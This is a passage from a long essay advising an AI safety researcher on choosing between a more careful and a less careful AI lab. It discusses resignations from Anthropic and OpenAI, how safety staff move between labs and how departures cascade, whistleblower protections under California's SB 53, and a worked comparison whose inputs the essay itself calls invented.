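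Many of the benefits also don't require a lab to be in the lead. A lab four months behind could still study models as strong as the best of four months ago, publish its findings and lobby. It would be less able to warn about a danger before anyone else encountered it. Ray, who hoped that Anthropic could become a lab with a good enough safety culture, found it hard to explain why having such a lab mattered. Research and influence are reasons to want a good lab near the front, but not necessarily to want it to win.

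### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post on X, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

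Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it very well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first despite the risk. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, loses this distinction by applying the criticism of OpenAI to the whole industry. The distinction matters to an applicant because, on Coxon's account, a lab can understand the danger better than its rival and still race.

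Coxon called joining this race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take on its own authority. He thought anyone trying to solve alignment at speed should be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. He was hopeful that American labs would agree to slow down, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

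David Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Giving up the shares makes it hard to argue that he wrote the post for money, though it doesn't make him right about Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly. NDTV quotes him agreeing that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone, and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried that AI improving itself could lead to superintelligence, and said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

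This reply confirms most of Coxon's claims about the danger but barely addresses his main accusation, which is that Anthropic keeps racing despite knowing the danger. The point that Anthropic is trying its best answers him only if one already accepts that the race is safer with Anthropic in it.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (26 November 2026, updated 1 December), he writes that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

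He thinks the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that the belief that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals itself causes trouble, because it gives people an unselfish reason to keep the company ahead and makes it easier to give up a safety principle that might make it lose the lead.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's history shows this happening. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more powerful. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually it came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Besides the dropped pledge to pause, he cites Anthropic's reversal of a plan to end an arrangement under which it keeps none of a business customer's data. Presumably keeping the data would have helped Anthropic detect misuse, but some customers would have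 left.

He also credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of its capabilities researchers to safety, and letting outside evaluators in. These steps required sacrifices, which counts against the idea that Anthropic will never risk its position. He still finds its overall effect hard to justify, for three reasons. By advancing the frontier, it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. It helped Chinese labs through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. And he thinks its hostile view of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

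Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to go on distrusting everyone else, because it uses that distrust to justify advancing the frontier. This matches the invented calculation above, where the benefit of being first shrinks as rivals become more careful. If Anthropic's staff concluded that OpenAI had become nearly as careful as they are, they would lose most of their reason for racing it. Zarkesh had been proud of his work and found this painful to consider, and he didn't see how much he had been rationalising until he left.

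Zarkesh worries most about the talks on slowing down. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs usually guard these figures closely, and could use them to agree on a pace, so he sees their publication as a gesture of good faith. He concedes that OpenAI may expect to gain from a rule based on them, and that they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But every possible rule will have flaws and favour somebody, and he fears that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection to a rule that would make it lose its lead.

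The letter can't show how fast other labs would have moved without Anthropic. Epoch's record partly fits his account. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year on top, and no lead since has lasted a third as long. But OpenAI and Google would have competed anyway, and GPT-4 may have led for a year only because rivals needed that long to catch up. Distillation works on any strong model that a company sells, so Chinese labs would have had others to learn from. His account is better evidence of how people inside Anthropic reason, because he was there and Coxon independently described the same belief. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly.

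### Safety work that strengthens a lab

Coxon and Zarkesh both had jobs that mainly made models more powerful. A safety employee's work does this less, and less directly, and neither of them argues that safety staff should leave. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good, if it questions some of its beliefs.

Their criticism is also no reason to choose the less careful lab. If Anthropic makes the race worse by pushing the frontier, a careless lab that pushes it just as hard does too. But someone who counted "helping the good lab win" as a reason to take the more careful lab's offer should give that reason much less weight, perhaps none.

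A careful lab's recruitment could speed up the race more than a careless lab's. Some gifted people who worry about catastrophe would refuse to build models at xAI but will build them at Anthropic, as Zarkesh did because he believed in its purpose. A respected safety team helps to attract them. Chughtai raises a related danger, safetywashing, in which a company improves its public image with safety work that does little for safety or mainly makes the models more capable. I don't know how to estimate how much one more employee adds to this effect, but it is probably more for a famous researcher than for the 120th member of the team.

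Some safety work strengthens a lab much more directly than other safety work. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, yet most of the reactions Zvi collected were negative, largely because the model was bad at working out what its users wanted. He thought it seemed pretty misaligned, although it scored four times as high as Fable 5.2 on one benchmark's alignment measure. Alignment work that made it better at understanding users would remove one of the main things putting customers off OpenAI's strongest model. Securing the weights or checking a model's behaviour inside the company would bring in far fewer subscriptions. Work on deception, the researcher's own subject, falls somewhere in between, because customers want a model that doesn't mislead them, but a good test for deception can also hold up a launch.

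## Where safety staff move, and what happens to the labs they leave

Other safety staff are choosing between labs too, and their choices change the labs. Xu expected safety researchers to gradually move to Anthropic because it is a pleasant place for them to work. If they come from other labs, those labs lose some of the people most likely to object to a rushed launch.

Each move to a more careful lab could make further moves more likely. When a safety employee leaves a careless lab, her old colleagues have one fewer person to back them up in an argument, and they find the work a little more frustrating. Whoever was already closest to leaving goes next, which makes the work even more frustrating for those who remain. Each arrival also makes the careful lab slightly more attractive.

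The safety staff who leave an AI lab would be the most worried ones, and those who stay would be less worried on average. This effect is called evaporative cooling, because a trapped gas gets colder when its fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) applied the idea to cults, which often become more fanatical after a prophecy fails, because the doubters leave and stop restraining the believers.

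After the departures from OpenAI, a reader of Chughtai's post about lab jobs argued that people who care about safety should take jobs even there, since the company would otherwise hire somebody who cares less. The reader expected the job to change a newcomer's views, and perhaps to draw her away from catastrophic risk towards everyday safety problems, but thought she would also shift the company's views a little.

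### How one departure can lead to others

Suppose ten people work on safety at a lab, and nine of them will each stay only if enough of the ten remain. The least patient needs all ten, the next needs nine, and so on down to someone who needs only two. The tenth person doesn't mind how many remain, but moves away for family reasons. That leaves nine, so the least patient person quits. That leaves eight, so the next person quits, and the departures continue until the lab has no safety staff. If the person who needed seven had been content with six, the departures would have stopped with six people still there.

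An eleventh employee who was prepared to stay regardless would have stopped the departures after the first, because ten people would still have remained. Nine others would stay because of her, so she would be worth far more than the marginal-value model implies. At a lab with 200 safety staff, hardly anyone's decision to stay depends on one colleague. This is a reason to take the second offer even if the leaders don't listen to her.

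Real people's limits won't follow such a neat pattern, though. If most of the team would stay provided four colleagues did, one person leaving or joining would make no difference. The new hire might also set off a chain of departures herself by leaving after a year.

### Moves between labs

No lab publishes figures on where its safety staff go. The best-known figures cover technical staff in general and come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which analysed public LinkedIn profiles. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire expected some of this, because Anthropic was the fashionable new start-up and Google DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff to lose. It also credited Anthropic's culture, which gives researchers a lot of autonomy.

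The ratios may partly reflect the labs' sizes. If one lab has four times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, four people will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire's retention figures show a much smaller difference. Anthropic kept 80% of its new hires for two years, Google DeepMind kept 78%, and OpenAI kept 67%. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that the start-ups' small size and short history make their retention hard to assess.

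SignalFire (2026) didn't update the figures on moves between labs, but Zeki Data, a British company, did a similar analysis that August. It tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, again using public information and without separating out safety staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

| Lab | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
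|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | not given |

Google DeepMind had about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has clearly weakened. But growth explains part of the gap between labs in this column. If two labs each lose a tenth of their staff in a year, the one growing by 152% hires about 16 people for each one it loses, and the one growing by 27% hires about four.

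Of the technical staff who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta wouldn't have attracted nearly as many as Anthropic if people were choosing mainly on safety. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Safety staff may care less about these things, but they get some of the same offers.

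Limits on publishing probably matter more to safety researchers as a reason to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said Google DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its stricter publishing rules. A researcher who wants other labs to use her work has a good reason to leave a lab that holds it back, even if she has no complaint about how it treats risk.

Most documented moves by safety staff have been from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike made that move after resigning in 2024, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Jan Hendrik Kirchner left OpenAI the same year and later co-wrote the 2026 study in which Anthropic's agents searched for alignment fixes. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, January 2026) reported that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI, and mentioned the departure of Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. Joe Benton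 and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety teams in 2026 but didn't go to a rival lab.

But OpenAI has also recruited well-regarded safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, whom it later fired. A handful of names isn't enough to estimate the net movement, and journalists are more likely to notice a well-known person than a junior tester.

### How many left OpenAI in 2024

The most quoted figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. He had left in April, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues. OpenAI defended its safety record but didn't give its own count.

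The estimate grew as others repeated it. Kokotajlo's "nearly half" referred to people working on long-term risks. By October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which would cover a larger group. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, then cited the same August report for the claim that more than half had left.

Even the original estimate is far above normal turnover. At the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, about four people out of thirty would leave in eight months, while Kokotajlo's numbers imply that fourteen did. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". That could mean each departure made the next more likely, or that thirty people reacted separately to the same events.

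Hiring also reduced the group's share of OpenAI's staff. The company had 770 employees when they campaigned for Altman's return in November 2023, and about 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete. Thirty long-term safety staff would have been about 4% of the first number, and sixteen are just under 1% of the second. If none of the thirty had left, they would still have been less than 2% of staff a year later, assuming that OpenAI hired nobody else for this work. So growth reduced their share slightly more than the departures did.

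### Why they left

The Uruguayan newspaper El Observador listed twelve departures up to September 2026 in which people publicly criticised the lab they had left, counting the group that founded Anthropic as one. Ten were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. None were from Google DeepMind, but its contracts barred staff from criticising it even after they left, so their silence is weak evidence of how they felt.

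Many of the statements about OpenAI express distrust of its leaders. Kokotajlo no longer believed that they would behave responsibly once they were close to building AI as capable as people. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who left in November 2024, found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee, apparently Ngo, wrote that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason he left, but bad safety policies were not. If policies had been the reason, he would have found out what security measures the company had and raised specific objections internally before leaving. He also thought it was really hard to know which policies a lab should adopt now, and that many of the policies he and other safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show.

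The people Shlegeris had talked to mostly cited unpleasant work and the hope of doing better research elsewhere, and Zac agreed that hardly any had left in protest. Another commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when leaving, and argued that nearly everyone who left in the previous year had made a big public statement. Someone replied that two of the people named, Ngo and Miles Brundage, hadn't given safety policies as their reason for leaving.

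Part of this dispute is about the word "protest". The commenter with the longer list also used it for people who left for a quieter job and criticised the company as they went. Shlegeris was describing motives, based on private conversations. Those conversations are probably better evidence of why people left than the public statements, although people who ask him for career advice may not be typical either.

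Other departures had nothing to do with safety. Infobae describes OpenAI executives who left in 2026 for health reasons, to found companies, or after OpenAI cut back their projects, and warns against reading every exit as a revolt against Altman. One commenter on Shlegeris's post wrote that leaving over safety sounds better than leaving over poor performance.

These reasons matter for evaporative cooling because only some of them depend on colleagues. Work becomes more unpleasant when allies leave, and research suffers when good collaborators do. Someone who leaves for the money or because she distrusts the chief executive would probably have left regardless of her colleagues. So if Shlegeris is right about the motives, a new colleague could do more to keep people at a careless lab than the public statements suggest.

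### Whether the labs left behind got worse

OpenAI has continued to lose safety leaders and close safety teams. Gizmodo lists the departing leaders, from Leike to Johannes Heidecke in July 2026. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo regards as the successor to superalignment, and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July, days before Heidecke's departure became public.

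The order of events counts against the explanation that the lab got worse because its concerned staff left. Fortune reports that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety, slightly more than in other accounts. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, in the same week that Sutskever resigned and before most of the departures Kokotajlo counted. The later departures can't have caused the rushed testing, though it may have been one reason for them.

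Commercial pressure was also rising at every lab. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more quickly, according to Gizmodo. SignalFire found in 2026 that the leading AI labs were coming to resemble large technology companies, with similar shares of staff in sales, marketing and design. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, described a "really bad equilibrium" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible has rivals that can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up.

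Comparing OpenAI before and after 2024 therefore can't separate the effect of the departures from that of the race. Comparing it with Anthropic helps a little. Anthropic gained some of the people OpenAI lost, so if staff made the main difference, its commitments should have held up better. Instead, it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic might have weakened its policies more without the new arrivals, but they didn't protect it from the pressure.

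Google DeepMind has kept its third place in the ratings despite losing many technical staff to Anthropic. Then, in August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who had supported international cooperation on AI, gave up day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, as Nolan reports. If the lab's safety record changes over the next year, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the change in leadership, the staff departures or the competition.

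Some evidence also suggests that concern at OpenAI persisted. In the summer of 2026, 394 of its employees signed the petition to slow down AI development, more than ten times the number of long-term safety staff Kokotajlo had counted two years before. Signing is much easier than spending a career on the problem, and the company had grown a lot. But that many signatures would be surprising if most of the worried staff had left.

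### Departures that put pressure on a lab

Leaving can also improve a lab's behaviour. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in 2024 that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world for a worried researcher to work, so the public should treat such researchers' resignations as a warning. An objection inside the company wouldn't have warned outsiders.

After the resignations of May 2024, OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, which journalists had exposed. It also set up a Safety and Security Committee and in August appointed Zico Kolter to its board, as Goldman reports. But a committee that makes recommendations is a modest gain for a company that lost both leaders of its main long-term safety team.

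The departures also didn't stop people from joining. OpenAI's technical staff has roughly doubled every year since 2022, according to Zeki. A company has little reason to fear losing critics it can replace within months. Threatening to leave also gives staff the most leverage before anyone has left, so after fourteen of thirty people have gone, the other sixteen have less to bargain with.

Kokotajlo doesn't regret joining OpenAI and thinks he probably made a positive difference there, but he wishes he had left before the board crisis. He also warned those who remained about groupthink. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view in a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so it's no surprise when a lab concludes that its winning the race would be good for humanity. Groupthink gets worse at a lab when safety staff leave, but gathering them in one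 place carries a similar danger. Zarkesh described the same belief about winning the race at Anthropic, where far more of the staff worry about catastrophe.

The largest example of safety-minded people leaving a lab together is the founding of Anthropic in 2021. Co-founder Benjamin Mann said they left OpenAI because they felt that safety wasn't the priority when it mattered, according to El Observador. Anthropic published a safety framework that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then imitated, and five of its eight founders signed the 2026 petition to slow down. OpenAI lost several senior people who might have opposed its later decisions, and gained a strong competitor. Someone who thinks the new standard outweighed those losses will worry less about where safety staff gather. The founders couldn't have set that standard from inside OpenAI, but by staying they might have had more influence over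 the lab that released ChatGPT.

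## How role and person change the answer

The researcher with two offers studies deception, and her results matter only if somebody uses them. An engineer who secures a lab's network depends much less on its leaders to make the work useful, while a press officer helps the lab succeed at whatever its leaders choose to do. Two people in different roles can therefore share the same beliefs about AI and both be right to choose different labs.

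### Which jobs depend on the lab

Protecting models from theft is the job whose value depends least on the lab's attitude to risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is, but that the value of communications work depends heavily on the company. Even leaders who dismiss talk of catastrophe don't want a rival to steal their model, so security staff at a careless lab can expect a budget and some cooperation.

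There are exceptions. Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM 5.3, so they don't need protection from theft. Security departments also watch their own company's staff. Before the October dismissals at OpenAI, its security staff asked safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. At a lab that dislikes criticism, an engineer hired to prevent theft might end up looking for a colleague who talked to a regulator.

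Research depends on the lab much more, because it needs computing power and permission to publish. A lab can also affect which questions its researchers ask. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Chughtai warns of incentives to produce work that fits the picture the leaders want to present. If they want their models to be seen as safe, a study of how to make a model follow instructions will probably go more smoothly than one showing that the model lies.

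Testers depend on managers to act on their results. If a test shows that a model would help somebody make a biological weapon and the managers release it unchanged, the test has prevented no harm, and the company can still mention it in its publicity. Monitoring depends a little less on managers, since a small team can sometimes catch misuse without asking anyone to change a plan.

Policy staff who write a lab's own rules are in the same position as testers. Those who deal with governments have a further problem, because they help the company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. 80,000 Hours thinks they often do useful work but worries about the conflict of interest. At a less careful lab, a skilled lobbyist might mostly help defeat laws that would have restrained the lab.

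Some jobs outside the safety team can also reduce risk. 80,000 Hours mentions an operations role that improves coordination between a safety team and the rest of the company.

A job can also change after someone applies for it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones. A safety researcher who ends up in product work at a careful lab loses most of the value she would have added, while at a careless lab she may do harm by strengthening a company she joined to restrain.

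### Junior staff as an inside alarm

Some people join a lab hoping to raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. Critics of working at labs argue that a junior employee is poorly placed to do this. Labs know that staff leak, so they will probably share key information only with senior people, and restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some staff already say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a newcomer is unlikely to learn more than they do.

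An employee can also usually blow the whistle only once, because the company can then move her away from sensitive work, even if the law stops it from firing her. She therefore has to wait for evidence that will convince outsiders, and it might not arrive in time.

This argument is strongest at a large lab. At a lab with six safety staff, a newcomer may be the only person who has run a particular test, and perhaps nobody senior plans to speak up. Testers also see the results before executives do. So a junior tester at a small lab could be quite useful for raising the alarm, while a junior researcher on a team of a hundred probably wouldn't be.

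### Who copes at a less careful lab

80,000 Hours lists six traits that make someone a better fit for an AI company:

- an excellent understanding of the risks;
- a habit of questioning the effect of their own work;
- the ability to follow tight security practices;
- financial and psychological readiness to leave;
- good social skills, if the job depends on persuading people;
- less than average sensitivity to incentives and social pressure.

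These traits matter at any lab, but most matter more at a less careful one. A safety employee there will have to ask favours of people who think her work is pointless, and keep working with them after they refuse. She may also have no colleague who would notice if she misunderstood a risk.

80,000 Hours adds that arguing badly for caution can do harm, because listeners conclude that the case is weak. It guesses that criticism is far more powerful from a high performer, so she should spend almost all her working time doing her job well. At a lab with six safety staff, she might be the only person some engineers meet who worries about catastrophe, and performing poorly would do more harm there than at a lab where they meet dozens.

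Few people have all of these traits. Someone who doesn't mind what her colleagues think of her is often not very good at persuading them, but Shlegeris's ten insiders would need to be both stubborn and likeable. An applicant who is clearly only one of these will probably do better at the careful lab, where other people can make up for what she lacks.

Savings matter because dismissal can come quickly, as Devin Kim alleges it did at xAI. They also make it easier to refuse a bad exit agreement, though few junior employees could afford to risk as much as Daniel Kokotajlo did. In 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

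Friends outside the company are a source of support, but 80,000 Hours mainly values them as a check on the employee's judgement. It advises her to always have people to talk to whose income does not depend on the company.

### Changing views

Chughtai expects people's views to move towards the median view of those around them, unless they are very sure of themselves and extremely good at arguing. He thinks the median person at a frontier lab may be less afraid of future systems than a newcomer from the safety field. The gap is larger at a less careful lab, so a newcomer's views could move further there.

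But she may also notice the drift more easily at a lab like xAI. Someone who arrives there thinking that AI could kill everyone will know within a month that her colleagues disagree. At Anthropic, many colleagues share that fear, and she may come to believe that the company ought to win the race, as Zarkesh did without noticing at the time. Her colleagues might also be right, in which case moving towards their view is an improvement.

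### Shares and speech

Lab employees receive a large part of their pay in shares, often on terms that reward staying. 80,000 Hours reports that some people therefore leave later than they think they should. Chughtai thought this was less of a problem at Google DeepMind and Meta, where staff can sell their shares on the stock market, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where they rarely could. That comparison is becoming outdated because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026. An employee who can sell regularly has less reason to care how a launch affects the company's value.

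Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and Jacob Coxon resigned after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He said this left him nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically waited until their shares vested. An Anthropic employee who has doubts in her fifth month would lose all her shares in the company if she left immediately, so she has a strong reason to wait until some of them vest.

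Limits on speech also differ between labs. Many Google DeepMind staff still have contracts that bar criticism of the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said the day before. That suggests freedom to speak, at least for someone in his position. A new hire might feel less safe saying the same. Chughtai notes that people also censor themselves even when no rule requires it, for instance by not publicly supporting a group that campaigns for a pause.

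### Whether lab work spoils a reputation

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu advised people to think hard about whether working at any lab might later make others see them as "corrupted". He compared this to how climate campaigners might distrust someone who had worked for an oil company, even if she had been trying to cut its emissions. He didn't see the safety staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind that way himself.

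One commenter asked for evidence and gave three counterexamples. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit and then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Beth Barnes worked at the same two labs and then founded METR. Xu answered that he was worried about the future, particularly public opinion after an AI disaster short of extinction.

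The three careers show that lab experience hadn't been a handicap by 2024, but not what would happen after a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of that. METR took on Joe Benton from Anthropic a month later, so evaluators evidently still trust some lab staff. The public may be less forgiving. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A government that owes its majority partly to those voters might hesitate to appoint someone from a lab.

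An accident would probably do the most damage to staff of the lab that caused it, and a less careful lab is more likely to cause one. An employee who had objected beforehand might fare well, but only if she could prove it without breaking her contract. 80,000 Hours thinks governments and independent evaluators may worry most about people who still own shares in their old company, and she can address that by selling hers.

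### What the law protects

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed at protecting whistleblowers in frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law gives staff two kinds of protection.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring their own published safety frameworks. Any employee who reports a violation to the state's Attorney General is protected from retaliation. Testers and policy staff at a careless lab can therefore point to its framework, which is binding even if the lab's leaders never took it seriously.

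When a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, only "covered employees" are legally protected if they report it. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps security staff, but a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them for testing.

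The law also requires the danger to involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack would have needed good reason to expect damage on that scale, unless the company was also breaking a rule.

The law, as published by FindLaw, protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore do little for someone who lost their job for talking to METR, as Tomek Korbak says he did.

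Fines for retaliation are small, at most $10,000 per violation. The employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which could matter a great deal because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

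Protection also varies by place and company:

- SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably taken other labs past that threshold.
- It applies only to people whose employment contracts come under California law, so Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law.
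- New York protects people who report a serious danger to even one person, and extends this to contractors. Its Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.
- In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

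A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect workers, including contractors, who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

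Congress could also weaken California's law. One version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own rules on risk transparency and incident reporting. Many of the violations an employee can now report in California are violations of such rules. The bill's Democratic co-author has proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

### Three candidates

The earlier comparison's formula can show how much the person and the role matter. As before, p is the chance that a lab's systems are the ones that matter (0.3 at the careful lab and 0.1 at the less careful one), and r is the share of risk that safety staff could remove.

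For the researcher and the engineer below, n is the number of colleagues in the same speciality, and k falls from 50 to 10 because a speciality needs fewer people. For the manager, n is the size of the whole safety team and k stays at 50. All the inputs are invented, and only the two results within a row can be compared.

| Candidate | At the careful lab | At the less careful lab | Careful | Less careful |
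|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior interpretability researcher | r = 0.5, n = 30 | r = 0.03, n = 1 | 0.00091 | 0.00023 |
| Senior security engineer | r = 0.5, n = 40 | r = 0.3, n = 5 | 0.00059 | 0.00125 |
| Manager who can't hire | makes 200 staff 1% more productive | raises r from 0.1 to 0.15 for 5 staff | 0.00120 | 0.00045 |
| Manager who can hire 15 people | the same | also raises n from 5 to 20 | 0.00120 | 0.00158 |

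The junior researcher's findings change nothing until somebody else acts on them, which is why r is so low at the less careful lab. r would have to reach about 0.12 for the two offers to be equal, and even then he would have one colleague to learn from instead of thirty. The formula also leaves out what other labs could do with his published work. He should take the careful lab's offer. 80,000 Hours thinks that skills and connections can matter more than direct impact early in a career, and in five years he might be much more useful at a less careful lab than he would be now.

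The less careful lab's leaders also want what the security engineer wants, so r stays high and the small team is a reason to join. She does about twice as much good at that lab as at the more careful one. This depends on the lab keeping its weights private and being close to the frontier, because a thief who can choose will target the strongest model. If p there were 0.05 instead of 0.1, she would do about as much good at either lab. She should also allow for the O-ring argument, since secure weights help less at a lab that would release a dangerous model anyway.

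The manager contributes mostly through other people's work. If she can persuade the less careful lab's leaders to listen more but can't hire, she improves the work of only five people, and the careful lab is much the better choice. If she can fill fifteen posts, the less careful lab is better. The figure in the table already subtracts what those fifteen people would have achieved as additional staff at the careful lab. But the advantage is small, and it disappears if she lasts less than about three-quarters as long as she would at the careful lab. Meta's Virtue AI team, which also arrived with senior backing, lasted about four months. She should accept the less careful lab's offer only if the letter includes the posts and the budget.

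### Questions with answers an applicant can check

Every lab will say that it cares about safety, so it is better to ask about things that leave a record:

- Will my contract, or anything I sign when I leave, limit what I can say about the company? She can read the contract, and ask former staff what the company gave them to sign.
- Does the company regard this post as covered by SB 53? She can ask for the answer in writing. Employers must also tell all staff about their rights under the law, according to Mondaq's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector*, so a current employee should be able to show her the notice.
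- When do my shares vest, when can I sell them, and can the company cancel them? The grant documents should state this.
- Who had this job before me, and what are they doing now? Public profiles usually show it, and she can call them.
- How many people hired for this team now do something else at the company? Public profiles help here too.
- How many posts and how much computing power did the team ask for last year, and how much did it get? Two members of the team, asked separately, should give roughly the same answer.

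At the lab with six safety staff, she could talk to the whole team in a few days.
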